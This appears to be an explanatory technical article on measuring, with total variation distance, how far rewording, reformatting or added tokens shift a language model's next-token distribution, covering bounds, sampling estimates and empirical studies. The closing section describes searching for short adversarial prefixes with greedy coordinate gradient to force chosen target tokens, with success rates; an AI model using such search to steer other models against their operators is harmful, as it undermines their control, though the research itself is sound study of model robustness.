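# How far a change in the prompt can move a language model's next-token distribution, measured in total variation

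## Next-token distributions and total variation distance

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words, parts of words and punctuation marks. Given a prompt, it assigns every token in a fixed vocabulary a probability of coming next. These probabilities form the next-token distribution. Changing the prompt generally changes this distribution. The user may intend that, as when asking about another country, but it is often an unwanted side effect, as when rewording a question, adding a line break or correcting a typo changes the answer.

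Total variation distance (TV) measures the change in the next-token distribution on a scale from 0 to 1. It is 0 when the two distributions are identical and 1 when no token has positive probability under both. Researchers have measured TV, or quantities close to it, on real models, and have also proved upper bounds on it. An upper bound of 1 or more is vacuous because TV never exceeds 1 for any model or pair of prompts.

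### From a prompt to probabilities

Most current language models are transformers, a type of neural network built from a stack of similar layers. The network turns each token of the prompt into a vector, a list of numbers. Each layer updates these vectors, partly through an operation called attention, which adds information from earlier positions to the vector at each position. A position's vector within the layers is called its hidden state. After the last layer, the model multiplies the hidden state at the last position by a final matrix to get one raw score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. Wu and Xu (2026) ran the experiments in *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning* on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which has 28 layers and a vocabulary of 152,064 token indices.

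The softmax function turns logits into probabilities. If z(v) is the logit of token v, its probability is

p(v) = exp(z(v)/T) / Σ exp(z(u)/T),

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary and T is the temperature, a positive number that the operator of the model chooses. Take T = 1 and a vocabulary of four tokens with logits 2.48, 1.61, 0.69 and 0. Their exponentials are about 12, 5, 2 and 1, which add up to 20, so the probabilities are 0.60, 0.25, 0.10 and 0.05. Adding the same constant to all four logits would multiply the numerator and the denominator by the same factor and leave the probabilities as they were. Only differences between logits matter. To write a text, a program draws one token from the distribution, appends it to the prompt and repeats the computation, so a difference at one step can carry into all later steps.

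### Three equivalent definitions

Suppose that a prompt gives the four tokens the probabilities (0.60, 0.25, 0.10, 0.05) and that a reworded prompt gives them (0.40, 0.35, 0.05, 0.20). TV is half the sum of the absolute differences:

TV(p, q) = ½ Σ |p(v) − q(v)| = ½ (0.20 + 0.10 + 0.05 + 0.15) = 0.25.

The sum has a factor of one half because it counts every shift twice, once at the token that loses probability and once at the token that gains it. Some authors leave out the factor, so their distance runs from 0 to 2.

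TV is also the largest difference between the probabilities that p and q give to any event, meaning any set of tokens, such as "every token that begins a refusal". The set of tokens whose probability fell produces this largest difference. In the example, these are the first and third tokens, whose combined probability fell from 0.70 before the rewording to 0.45 after it, a difference of 0.25. A change in the prompt therefore moves the probability of any property of the next token by at most the TV. If a grader gives each token a mark between 0 and 1, the expected mark also moves by at most the TV. Someone who sees a single token and has to guess which of two equally likely prompts produced it can be right at most (1 + TV)/2 of the time, which is 62.5% in the example.

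A third definition uses couplings. A coupling of p and q is a way of drawing two tokens together so that the first, looked at alone, follows p and the second follows q. TV is the smallest probability, over all couplings, that the two tokens differ. In the example, the smaller of the two probabilities at each token is 0.40, 0.25, 0.05 and 0.05, which sum to a shared mass of 0.75. A coupling can draw one token from this shared part with probability 0.75 and use it for both, and otherwise draw the first token from what is left of p and the second from what is left of q. The two tokens then differ with probability 0.25. No coupling can make this probability smaller, because for any event A, p(A) − q(A) is at most the probability that the first token lies in A and the second does not, which requires the tokens to differ.

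Other couplings make the two draws disagree more often. Levin's *Coupling* compares two ways of tossing a pair of coins with head probabilities p and q. Independent tosses disagree with probability p + q − 2pq. If one random number between 0 and 1 decides both tosses, they disagree with probability |p − q|, which equals the TV distance. With more than two outcomes, sharing a random number does not always reduce disagreement to the TV distance. Independent draws from the two four-token distributions above disagree about 66% of the time. Sharing one random number, with the tokens laid side by side along the interval from 0 to 1 in the order given, reduces this to 40%, compared with the optimum of 25%.

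### Why total variation and not KL divergence

Practitioners most often compare language models using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, KL(p‖q) = Σ p(v) ln(p(v)/q(v)). For the example it is 0.159 in one direction and 0.198 in the other. Price, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Total Variation Distance Estimation in Autoregressive Models*, give several reasons to prefer TV. It always lies between 0 and 1, and it limits how much the probability that the output passes any given test can change. KL has no upper limit and is infinite whenever p gives some probability to a token that q rules out. This happens in ordinary use because many services sample only from the k most likely tokens. A cut-off of 30 for p and 20 for q makes KL infinite but barely changes TV. KL has one large advantage, a chain rule, by which the divergence between two distributions over whole texts is the sum of the expected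 divergences at each token. TV has no such decomposition.

Pinsker's inequality connects the two measures:

TV(p, q) ≤ √(KL(p‖q)/2).

In the example, the right-hand side is 0.28, slightly above the true TV of 0.25. The inequality guarantees a small TV when KL is small, but it is vacuous once KL reaches 2. A small TV does not guarantee a small KL, which can be infinite even when TV is 0.001.

### From logits to total variation

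Most mathematical analyses of a network end with a statement about its logits, which must then be converted into one about probabilities. Let e be the largest amount by which any logit moves. At temperature 1, TV is at most the hyperbolic tangent tanh(e/2). Wu and Xu prove this by tracking the odds of a set of tokens.

Let A be the set of tokens whose probability rises, with total probability P before the change and Q after it, so that TV = Q − P. Moving the logits multiplies the exponential of each token in A by at most exp(e), and that of each token outside A by at least exp(−e). The odds of A therefore grow by a factor of at most exp(2e):

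Q/(1 − Q) ≤ exp(2e) × P/(1 − P).

Solving for Q gives an upper limit on Q − P that depends only on P and e. Setting the limit's derivative with respect to P to zero shows that it is largest at P = 1/(1 + exp(e)), where Q is exp(e)/(1 + exp(e)). The difference between them is (exp(e) − 1)/(exp(e) + 1), which is tanh(e/2). Since tanh(x) is at most x for positive x, TV is also at most e/2.

For e = 0.1 the bound is 0.05, for e = 1 it is 0.46, and for e = 4 it is 0.96. The simpler bound e/2 is nearly as good for small movements but becomes vacuous at e = 2, because total variation distance never exceeds 1. An analysis therefore has to control every logit to within a fraction of a unit to support a useful conclusion about probabilities.

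A sharper bound uses the range of the logit changes, meaning the largest change minus the smallest, instead of e. TV is at most tanh(range/4). Adding the same constant to every logit can change e, but it changes neither the range nor the distribution. The range is never more than 2e, so this bound implies the one above. Cohen and Fausti (2023), in *Hyperbolic contractivity and the Hilbert metric on probability measures*, proved the underlying inequality for probability distributions in general. In the four-token example, suppose the exponentials change from 12, 5, 2 and 1 to 8, 7, 1 and 4. The logits then change by −0.41, +0.34, −0.69 and +1.39. The largest movement, 1.39, gives a bound of 0.60, and the range, 2.08, gives 0.48. The true TV is 0.25.

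Neither bound can be improved without further information about the starting distribution. With two tokens, if the first logit rises by 1 and the second falls by 1, the first token's probability can go from 0.27 to 0.73, a change of exactly tanh(1/2). *Taming Softmax at the Limits of Muon* (Somasundaram, Guille-Escuret and colleagues, 2026) proves the stronger result that, for any set of logit changes, some starting logits bring the TV arbitrarily close to tanh(range/4). The paper also shows why the average size of the changes is a poor substitute for the range. If one logit out of 152,064 rises by 4 and the rest don't change, the root-mean-square change is about 0.01, yet the TV can reach 0.76.

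Real distributions are usually far from this worst case. Wu and Xu ran the same weights on the same 500 short prompts through different software and number formats, and made 7,000 comparisons of the resulting distributions. None broke the bound, but the average TV was only about 7% of the average of e/2, because e is the largest movement anywhere in the vocabulary, while nearly all the probability is on a few tokens. Some shifts were still large. In the configuration with the largest differences, the mean TV was 0.07 and the maximum was 0.93.

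They also found that, with weights, prompt and serving software fixed, processing a prompt in a batch of 50 instead of alone moved the distribution by an average TV of 0.011 and changed the most likely token on 1% of prompts. If rewording a prompt appears to have an effect no larger than this, the difference could come from how the prompts were processed, unless the experimenter ran both under identical conditions.

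### Temperature and greedy decoding

Softmax divides every logit by the temperature T before taking exponentials. A movement of e in the logits therefore acts like a movement of e/T, and the bound becomes tanh(e/(2T)). Low temperatures weaken it quickly:

| Temperature | e = 0.1 | e = 1 | e = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.025 | 0.24 | 0.76 |
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.46 | 0.96 |
| 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.76 | 0.999 |
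| 0.1 | 0.46 | 0.9999 | above 0.9999 |

The actual TV need not follow the bound. In the four-token example, it rises from 0.15 at temperature 2 to 0.25 at temperature 1 and 0.36 at temperature 0.25. It then falls to 0.21 at temperature 0.1 and approaches zero as the temperature does, because both distributions have the same most likely token and lowering the temperature concentrates the probability on it.

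Greedy decoding, the limit as temperature approaches 0, always picks the token with the highest logit. Each distribution therefore puts probability 1 on a single token, and the TV between two distributions is either 0 or 1. Suppose the two highest logits are 5.00 and 4.99 and a new prompt swaps them. At temperature 1, this 0.01 change in the logits can produce a TV of at most 0.005, but under greedy decoding the TV is 1.

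The margin, which is the gap between the highest and second-highest logits, protects the greedy choice. Wu and Xu show that the top token cannot change if the range of the logit changes is smaller than the margin, which is guaranteed when every logit moves by less than half the margin. The median margin over their 500 prompts was 2.31, but on 39 prompts it was below 0.25. In five of their configurations, which used 16-bit arithmetic and had small logit differences, the greedy token changed only on prompts among these 39. A model can thus be stable on most prompts and fragile on a few, and the margin identifies the fragile ones in advance.

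### The data-processing inequality

Passing two distributions through the same later process cannot increase their TV. Let K(b|a) be the probability that the process turns a into b. Starting from p, the outcome b has probability Σ p(a)K(b|a), and likewise for q. Hence the TV after processing is

½ Σ_b |Σ_a (p(a) − q(a)) K(b|a)| ≤ ½ Σ_a |p(a) − q(a)| Σ_b K(b|a) = TV(p, q),

where the last step holds because the probabilities K(b|a) add up to 1 for each a. Couplings give the same result without algebra. Draw the two inputs so that they differ as rarely as possible, and whenever they agree, run the process once and use its output for both. The outputs can then differ only when the inputs did.

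Processing the token often reduces the TV. If a program reports only whether the token was one of the first two in the example, the two distributions become (0.85, 0.15) and (0.75, 0.25), and the TV drops from 0.25 to 0.10. If it reports whether the token was the first or third, the TV stays at 0.25. Strong data-processing inequalities, the subject of the survey *Strong data-processing inequalities for channels and Bayesian networks* (2015), quantify this loss. For TV, they use Dobrushin's coefficient, which is the largest TV between the outputs of the process for any two fixed inputs. The TV after processing is at most the original TV times this coefficient. To see why, let t be the TV between p and q, and remove the probability they share. Each remainder has mass t. If both are rescaled to total 1, the TV between them after processing is at most the coefficient, and scaling back by t gives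 the bound.

A language model is itself such a process, with prompts as inputs and next tokens as outputs. Two different fixed prompts are distributions with all their mass on different points, so the TV between them is 1. The inequality then gives a bound of 1, which is useless because TV never exceeds 1. The bound can become useful if a random step alters each prompt before the model receives it. Two slightly different prompts can then lead to many of the same altered prompts, so the TV between the two distributions of altered prompts can be well below 1. The TV between the resulting next-token distributions can be no larger, whatever the model's weights are.

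### Which two distributions are being compared

A perturbation mechanism is a random rule T(.|X) that turns a prompt X into an altered prompt. (T here is not temperature.) For example, the mechanism in *Perturbation is All You Need for Extrapolating Language Models* (Cen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) picks some tokens of the prompt at random, generates synonyms for them and inserts the synonyms at random positions. The randomised model then predicts the next token from the altered prompt. P(.|X) is the original model's next-token distribution, and R(.|X) is the randomised model's, which is the average of P over altered prompts drawn from T(.|X). Three comparisons involve these distributions, and a result about one is easy to mistake for a result about another.

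- P(.|X) against P(.|X′): one ordinary model at two fixed prompts. This is the sensitivity that a user of an unmodified model meets. Xiang (2026), in *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers*, makes a comparison of this type, although on hidden states instead of probabilities.
- P(.|X) against R(.|X): a model and its randomised version at the same prompt. This is the cost of randomising, the amount by which the added noise changes the prediction. It is at most the average TV between P at X and P at the altered prompts.
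- R(.|X) against R(.|X′): a randomised model at two prompts. The data-processing inequality applies here, and the bound is the TV between T(.|X) and T(.|X′).

A randomised model can be much less sensitive to the prompt than the original model. In the extreme case, the mechanism replaces every prompt with the same fixed sentence, so the randomised model gives the same distribution for all prompts and its sensitivity is zero. The randomised model is then useless, and its distance from the original model can be close to 1. The original model is exactly as sensitive as before. The only general link between the two sensitivities comes from the triangle inequality. The original model's TV between X and X′ is at most the randomised model's TV between them, plus the TV between the two models at X, plus the TV between the two models at X′. If the randomised model's TV is 0.05 and the two models are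 0.10 apart at each prompt, the original model can still move by up to 0.25.

Much of the literature on TV in language models holds the prompt fixed and varies the model. Price and colleagues estimate the distance between two services that run the same weights, and the main theorems of Cen and colleagues concern pairs of models that agree on all training prompts. These results do not measure sensitivity to the prompt, even where the formulas look the same.

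### Lipschitz bounds and single-token edits

A function has Lipschitz constant L if its output never moves more than L times as far as its input. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) reviews the use of these constants for neural networks. The constants are convenient mainly because they multiply across layers. If one layer has constant 2 and the next has constant 3, the two together have a constant of at most 6.

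The Lipschitz constant of softmax depends on how changes in the logits and probabilities are measured. Nair (2025), in *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz*, proved that the constant is ½ when the same norm measures both, where earlier work had typically assumed 1. The bound TV ≤ e/2 also has constant ½, but it measures the change in the logits by the largest change in any logit, e, and the change in the probabilities by TV. If each of 152,064 logits moves by 0.1, Nair's result for sums of absolute values limits TV to about 3,800, which is uninformative because TV never exceeds 1, while e/2 limits it to 0.05.

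For prompts of equal length, a natural distance is the Hamming distance, the number of positions at which their tokens differ. Edit distance, or Levenshtein distance, also allows insertions and deletions. *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher, 2025) computes Lipschitz constants in that distance for convolutional text classifiers, which are simpler networks than language models. On a news-classification dataset, its method certified that the classifier's answer was correct and would stay correct under any single edit for 38.80% of texts, and under any two edits for 13.93%.

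Both distances count in whole numbers, and this has an awkward consequence for TV. Two different prompts are at least 1 apart, and TV is at most 1, so the inequality

TV(P(.|X), P(.|X′)) ≤ L × (Hamming distance between X and X′)

holds with L = 1 for every model that anyone could build. Only a constant below 1 is informative, and even then only for prompts that differ in fewer than 1/L tokens. With L = 0.1, the bound is vacuous from ten changed tokens onwards.

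The smallest valid constant is the largest TV that any single-token edit can cause, since we can change X into X′ one token at a time and add up the TV from each step. A constant below 1 therefore means that no single-token edit to any prompt changes the next-token distribution completely. This can be a very weak guarantee. Softmax gives every token some positive probability, so a constant of 0.9999 may well hold for an ordinary model at temperature 1, even if one edit can change its distribution almost completely.

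A useful model cannot have a Lipschitz constant much lower than 1 in Hamming distance. Changing "France" to "Japan" in the prompt "The capital of France is" gives a Hamming distance of 1, assuming that each country and each capital is a single token. If the model gives "Paris" a probability of at least a on the first prompt and "Tokyo" at least a on the second, then the probability of "Paris" falls from at least a to at most 1 − a, so the TV is at least 2a − 1. A model that gives both capitals a probability of at least 98% therefore has a constant of at least 0.96. Conversely, if the constant is L, the probability of the right answer is at most (1 + L)/2 on at least one of the two prompts, which is 75% for L = 0.5 and 55% for L = 0.1. Replacing "big" with "large" is also a Hamming distance of 1, so a bound that depends only on Hamming distance allows a synonym to change the distribution as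 much as a different country does.

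## Measured shifts under rewording, reformatting and added tokens

A bound that holds for every edit must allow for the most disruptive one, so it gives little information about how far ordinary rewording shifts the distribution. Those shifts have to be measured, and the accuracy of the measurement depends on how much of the next-token distribution the model's interface returns.

### Full, truncated and sampled outputs

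Anyone who runs an open-weight model can read all its logits and compute the total variation exactly, apart from the small noise that a served model produces even when the same query is repeated.

Some interfaces return only the probabilities of the most likely tokens. Let S be the set of tokens listed for both prompts, and let r(p) and r(q) be the probability that each distribution leaves for all other tokens. Merging those other tokens into one gives a lower bound on TV, by the data-processing inequality. Assuming that the two remainders have no token in common gives an upper bound:

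½ (Σ_S |p(v) − q(v)| + |r(p) − r(q)|) ≤ TV(p, q) ≤ ½ (Σ_S |p(v) − q(v)| + r(p) + r(q)).

The gap between the bounds equals the smaller remainder. In the earlier four-token example, the probabilities are (0.60, 0.25, 0.10, 0.05) before the rewording and (0.40, 0.35, 0.05, 0.20) after it. If the interface lists only the top two tokens, the absolute differences on these tokens add up to 0.30, and the remainders are 0.15 and 0.25. The TV therefore lies between 0.20 and 0.35, and its true value is 0.25.

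Rescaling the listed probabilities so that they add up to 1 gives an estimate of total variation that can fall outside the bounds. In the example, the estimate is 0.17, below the lower bound of 0.20. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) rescales the probabilities of the top 20, 50 or 100 tokens in this way when comparing a model with an edited version of itself.

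If the interface returns only text, the experimenter can sample many answers to each prompt and compute the TV between the observed frequencies. This plug-in estimate is too high on average. TV is the largest difference p(A) − q(A) over all events A, and the estimate uses whichever event differs most in the samples. The expected value of a maximum is at least the maximum of the expected values, so chance differences raise the estimate. If both prompts give the distribution (0.60, 0.25, 0.10, 0.05), the true TV is 0, but 100 samples from each give an estimate of about 0.08 on average. For two identical uniform distributions over 1,000 tokens, 100 samples from each give about 0.91, because the two samples share few tokens. The bias is worse for whole answers, since almost every long answer is unique.

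One remedy is to choose the event with half of the samples and measure its frequency with the other half. On average, the resulting estimate is no more than the true TV. Another is to compute the same estimate for two batches of answers to a single prompt and use the result as a baseline. KL divergence is even harder to estimate from samples. According to *Total Variation Distance Estimation in Autoregressive Models*, no finite number of samples is enough in general, because the experimenter would have to discover every token with positive probability.

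Several recent studies report the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) instead of TV. It is the average of the KL divergences of p and q from their midpoint, (p + q)/2. With logarithms to base 2, it runs from 0 to 1 and limits the TV on both sides:

JSD ≤ TV ≤ √(2 ln 2 × JSD).

The second inequality follows from Pinsker's inequality, because p and q are each half as far from their midpoint as from each other. In the four-token example, the JSD is 0.061, so the TV is between 0.061 and 0.29.

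Large shifts may involve only a few tokens. *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) compares prompts that contain a cue to the user's identity with neutral ones. In the high-divergence cases inspected, 20 tokens out of a vocabulary of 33,000 to 152,000 accounted for over 90% of the Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD). A truncated list of tokens can therefore capture most of such a shift.

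### Early studies of formatting and rephrasing

Early work on prompt sensitivity mostly measured accuracy. Sclar and colleagues varied only the separators, capitalization and spacing of prompts and found that accuracy differed by up to 76 points, according to the review in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026). The same review describes a 2024 study by Mizrahi and colleagues, who tested 20 models on 39 tasks and found that paraphrasing the instruction changed the models' ranking as well as their scores.

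A difference in accuracy gives a lower bound on TV, because TV limits how much the expected score can change. If accuracy falls by 76 percentage points, the average TV between the answer distributions under the two formats is at least 0.76. This bound applies to the distribution the program takes its answers from. If the program always takes the top-scoring answer, as in greedy decoding, the TV at temperature 1 may be far below 0.76. Accuracy can also stay the same while many answers change, if as many go from wrong to right as from right to wrong.

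*What Did I Do Wrong?* (Errica, Siracusano and colleagues, 2024) proposes two measures for classification tasks, one of which uses TV. Errica and colleagues gave models 30 versions of each instruction, the original and 29 rephrasings, and averaged the predictions for each text over all 30. Sensitivity is the entropy of this average, divided by its largest possible value, ln C for C classes. Consistency is 1 minus the TV between the averages for two texts of the same class. It compares different texts after averaging has removed the differences between wordings, so neither measure gives the TV between two wordings.

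Errica and colleagues' data still allow the average TV to be calculated. They set the temperature to 0, so each version of the instruction yields a single label, and the average TV between two versions is the share of pairs whose labels differ. Llama-3-70B had to sort questions by the type of answer they call for. It put a question about the date of the Hindenburg disaster in the right class, "Number", under 17 of the 30 versions, with a sensitivity of 0.67, so at least 51% of the pairs disagreed. Errica and colleagues then added a sentence to the instruction stating that questions about dates belong in this class. With that sentence, the model was right under 29 of the 30 versions, the sensitivity fell to 0.08, and 7% of the pairs disagreed, which shows that the ambiguity of the original instruction had caused most of the instability.

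Average sensitivities were much lower than in this example. With the simplest type of instruction, they ranged from 0.018 to 0.157 over five datasets for Llama-3-70B and from 0.053 to 0.223 for Mixtral-8x7B. With six classes, sensitivity is 0.08 if one of 30 versions produces a different label from the rest. For a minority of texts, the label depends heavily on the wording, which the averages don't show.

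### Measurements from 2026

Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, come closest to measuring the shift itself. They had GPT-5.2 paraphrase one randomly chosen sentence in each of 919 multiple-choice medical exam questions from MedQA, then compared the probabilities that two models gave to the answer options before and after the change. The TV ranges in the table follow from the inequalities above.

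| Model | Mean JSD | Implied mean TV | Changed answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 0.096 | 0.10 to 0.36 | 14.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 0.032 | 0.03 to 0.21 | 6.0% |

These figures cover only the answer options, so they leave out shifts among other tokens. A light paraphrase moved the distribution by a moderate amount on average, and moved it less in the larger model.

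Yang and colleagues used the paraphrases as a baseline for another edit, which swapped the patient's gender in questions where gender should not matter. The swap changed 14.9% of the smaller model's answers and paraphrasing changed 14.1%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Without the baseline, the effect of the swap would have looked like gender bias. For the larger model, the rates were 7.4% and 6.0%, a small but statistically significant difference.

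Larger edits had larger effects, though not in proportion. On 100 clinical cases, Yang and colleagues had GPT-5.2 paraphrase between 5% and 60% of the tokens. The share of changed answers from Llama-3.1-8B rose from 6% to 14% on one yes-or-no question and from 5% to 13% on another. Changing twelve times as many tokens produced two to three times as many changed answers, while a bound proportional to Hamming distance would allow twelve times the shift.

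The effect of an edit also depends on what the prompt asks. Yang and colleagues swapped the patient's gender and then asked whether the patient was male, so the correct answer changed with the edit. The model's answer changed in 87% of cases for Llama-3.1-8B and 96% for Llama-3.1-70B. The mean JSD exceeded the mean for paraphrases by 0.70 and 0.95 respectively, so the mean TV was at least that large.

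Some prompt changes shift the distribution but change very few answers. In a test on short biographies, changing the subject's gender to female lowered the log-odds of "professor" against "nurse" by about 0.5 in Qwen3-32B. A shift of that size can move a two-option distribution by at most tanh(0.5/4), or 0.12, in total variation. The actual movement was usually much smaller, because the two logits were typically many units apart. The gender swap changed only 0.7% more answers than a paraphrase did.

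The available figures for commercial models measure accuracy. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) altered the questions of six multiple-choice benchmarks by introducing typos and spacing errors, padding the prompt with characters such as quotation marks and line breaks, adding context such as a persona, or having GPT-4o paraphrase the question. The table gives the average drop in accuracy, in percent, for five of their eight models.

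| Model | Typos and spacing | Padding | Added context | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Each figure is the drop in accuracy under the worst alteration in its group, so a typical alteration lowers accuracy less. Paraphrasing barely changed the accuracy of any model in the table except GPT-5, while typos and spacing errors lowered every model's accuracy by between 6% and 10%. Lost information is unlikely to explain the drops, since reviewers judged that 99.8% of the altered questions they checked kept everything needed for the answer. Romanou and colleagues suggest that a paraphrase written by a language model may make a question easier by putting it into more standard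 language.

Romanou and colleagues also found that changes to the prompt can account for up to half of the variance in whether a model answers correctly. If a model is right 80% of the time, that variance is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. If half of it comes from the prompt, the model would answer one of two randomly chosen versions of a question correctly and the other incorrectly 16% of the time. Because they ran each version only once, their estimate includes any randomness in the model's sampling.

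On open-ended questions, rewording can matter much more than formatting. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports a test in which four models answered five survey questions, such as their occupation or main news source, 200 times each at temperature 1. Choosing one of ten paraphrases at random for each call raised the entropy of the answers by an average of 0.98 nats, equivalent to 2.7 times as many equally likely answers. Choosing one of six variants that differed only in whitespace and punctuation raised it by 0.01 nats. The increase under paraphrasing implies that at least one paraphrase gave a different distribution from the original prompt, although entropy does not measure the difference in TV.

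The type of rewording matters too. In an annotation task in *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026), results from a prompt with restructured clauses differed from those of other phrasings by 8 to 28 percentage points. Replacing words with synonyms changed the results by only 3 points, which was not statistically significant. *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (2026) compares seven types of prompt modification, including paraphrases and spacing errors, across 11 models.

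### How much of the sensitivity comes from scoring

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of the reported sensitivity comes from how researchers mark answers. For multiple-choice questions, many evaluations compute the probability that the model gives to each listed option and grade the most probable one as its answer, without letting the model write one. For open questions, they often search the model's text for an expected pattern, so a correct answer in an unexpected form counts as wrong.

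Hua and colleagues tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the accuracy of Gemma-2-9B under probability scoring ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. When the model instead wrote its answers and another language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, judged them, the standard deviation fell to 0.5 points, around a mean of 90%. The ranking of the four open-weight models also became more stable, with the average correlation between templates rising from 0.30 to 0.92. On GPQA Diamond, a harder science benchmark, that correlation rose only from 0.15 to 0.50.

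Probability scoring is also sensitive to the wording of the answers. In *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?*, Janeiro, Videau and colleagues (2026) trained one model on English documents and another on Spanish translations of the same documents. On a set of easier science questions, the English model scored 71.6% and the Spanish model 66.3% under probability scoring. When the models wrote their own answers, they scored 33.1% and 33.2%. Replacing each correct answer with its most probable paraphrase raised the accuracy of one-billion-parameter models by about 8 points. Janeiro and colleagues propose scoring each option by the most probable of up to six wordings, and report the same pattern in open-weight models with 70 and 120 billion parameters.

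These results are compatible with large shifts in the next-token distribution. If one template asks for a letter and another for a number, the most likely next token may change from "B" to "2", with a TV close to 1, even though the model has chosen the same option. If that option is right, a judge marks both answers "correct". The data-processing inequality allows this merging to remove any amount of TV. A change in judged accuracy therefore measures only the shift that remains after answers with the same mark are merged. This is the relevant quantity for a user who only needs the right answer, but a program that reads the next token directly is exposed to the whole shift.

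Accuracy can also stay stable while correctness on individual questions changes. Human annotators checked the answers to 50 questions from each of Hua and colleagues' six benchmarks. All 12 templates led to the same mark on 73% of the questions overall, but on only 52% of those from GPQA Diamond. The overall figure and the reported agreement statistic (a Fleiss's kappa of 0.81) together imply that two randomly chosen templates lead to different marks on between 4.5% and 9.3% of questions, with gains and losses largely cancelling in the average.

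Scoring also doesn't easily explain the effect of typos in Brittlebench, where the models wrote out the letter of their answer. The two studies' results agree more than their conclusions suggest. In both, rewording by a language model had little effect on most models' average accuracy. Romanou and colleagues found their most consistent losses with typos and spacing errors, which Hua and colleagues did not test.

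A language model used as a judge has its own prompt, which can also affect the result. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) examines how sensitive judges are to the wording of that prompt. Hua and colleagues obtained nearly the same results on ARC-Challenge with a second judge, GPT-4o-mini, which is some reassurance for their study.

### Testing for a shift in sampled answers

When only sampled text is available, two answers can differ by chance even if the change to the prompt had no effect. To account for this, Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, sample k answers to the original prompt and k to the altered one, and convert each answer into a vector that represents its meaning. They then compute the similarities between pairs of answers to the original prompt, and between answers to the original prompt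 and answers to the altered one. If the alteration has no effect, the two sets of similarities should have similar distributions. The effect size is the Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) between those distributions.

To test whether this effect size could be due to chance, Rauba and colleagues pool the 2k answers, randomly split them into two groups of k many times, and compute the JSD for each split. The p-value is the share of splits, including the original, with a JSD at least as large as the original's. The test needs no further calls to the model. It is valid because every split is equally likely if both prompts have the same answer distribution.

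In one experiment, nine models answered a medical question with and without an added instruction to act in a certain role. None of four medical roles, such as doctor or nurse, significantly changed the answers of GPT-4 or GPT-3.5. Two of four unrelated roles, including comedian, significantly changed GPT-4's answers, and three changed GPT-3.5's. For Gemma-2-9B, three of the medical roles caused significant changes and none of the unrelated roles did. Across all nine models, 18 of the 72 combinations of model and role had a p-value below 0.05, where chance alone would produce about four.

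With unlimited samples, the effect size, which is the JSD between the similarity distributions, would be a lower bound on the TV between the answer distributions. This follows from the data-processing inequality, because each similarity score is computed from a pair of answers. With few samples, the estimate is again biased upward. The effect sizes for the medical roles in GPT-4 were between 0.20 and 0.25, even though none was significant. The p-value is therefore more informative here than the effect size, but it indicates only whether there is a shift, and with enough samples even a tiny shift becomes significant. The test can also miss changes that don't affect the similarities.

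Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025) also developed a token-by-token version of their method in *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models*. They replace one token of the prompt at a time with its nearest neighbours, the tokens whose vectors are closest to its own. For each replacement, they sample new answers and compute the energy distance from the original answers, which is twice the average distance between answers from different sets, minus the average distance within each of the two sets. They average over the neighbours to get a score for each token and display the scores as shading over the prompt. In one example, a request for legal advice, the shading shows that the answers depend on a person's name, which should be irrelevant.

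Each replacement changes one token (Hamming distance 1), so the scores show how sensitivity varies across a prompt. They are averages over similar tokens, so they don't bound the effect of the worst replacement. Rauba and colleagues also average the p-values, but an average of p-values must be doubled to be a valid p-value. The scores are most useful for deciding which parts of a prompt to examine further. Long prompts also require many model calls. A 100-token prompt, with five neighbours per token and 20 answers per replacement, needs 10,000.

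All these tests depend on the wording the experimenter starts from. For simulated surveys, in which language models answer in place of people, *When prompt perturbations break your A/B test* (2026) proposes a test designed to be stable across equivalent wordings.

### Prefixes found by search

An adversary, or a developer trying to control a model, can search for a prompt change that has the desired effect. Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Magic Word?*, treated this as a problem in control theory, the study of how inputs can steer a system. They took passages of 8 to 32 tokens from Wikipedia, chose a target token and searched for a prefix of at most ten tokens, meaningful or not, that would make the target the most likely next token.

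For prefixes of up to three tokens, the researchers tried every token in the vocabulary, kept the one that most increased the target's probability, then repeated the step to add another token in front of it. For prefixes of four, six, eight and ten tokens, they used greedy coordinate gradient, an algorithm that starts from random tokens and uses the model's gradients to find promising replacements. The table shows how often they succeeded with prefixes of at most ten tokens.

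| Target token | Falcon-7b | Llama-7b | Falcon-40b |
|---|---|---|---|
| The token that actually follows in the text | 97.2% | 98.6% | 97.0% |
| One of the model's 75 most likely tokens | 89.4% | 85.5% | 85.7% |
| A token chosen at random from the vocabulary | 46.4% | not tested | not tested |

For tokens that actually follow in the text, the search's failure rate fell roughly exponentially as the permitted prefix length grew. Some of the least likely tokens in the vocabulary became the most likely with a prefix of four tokens or fewer. Among the randomly chosen targets that the search could reach, a token's original rank hardly predicted how long a prefix it needed. All the success rates are lower bounds, because a suitable prefix may exist even when the search fails to find one.

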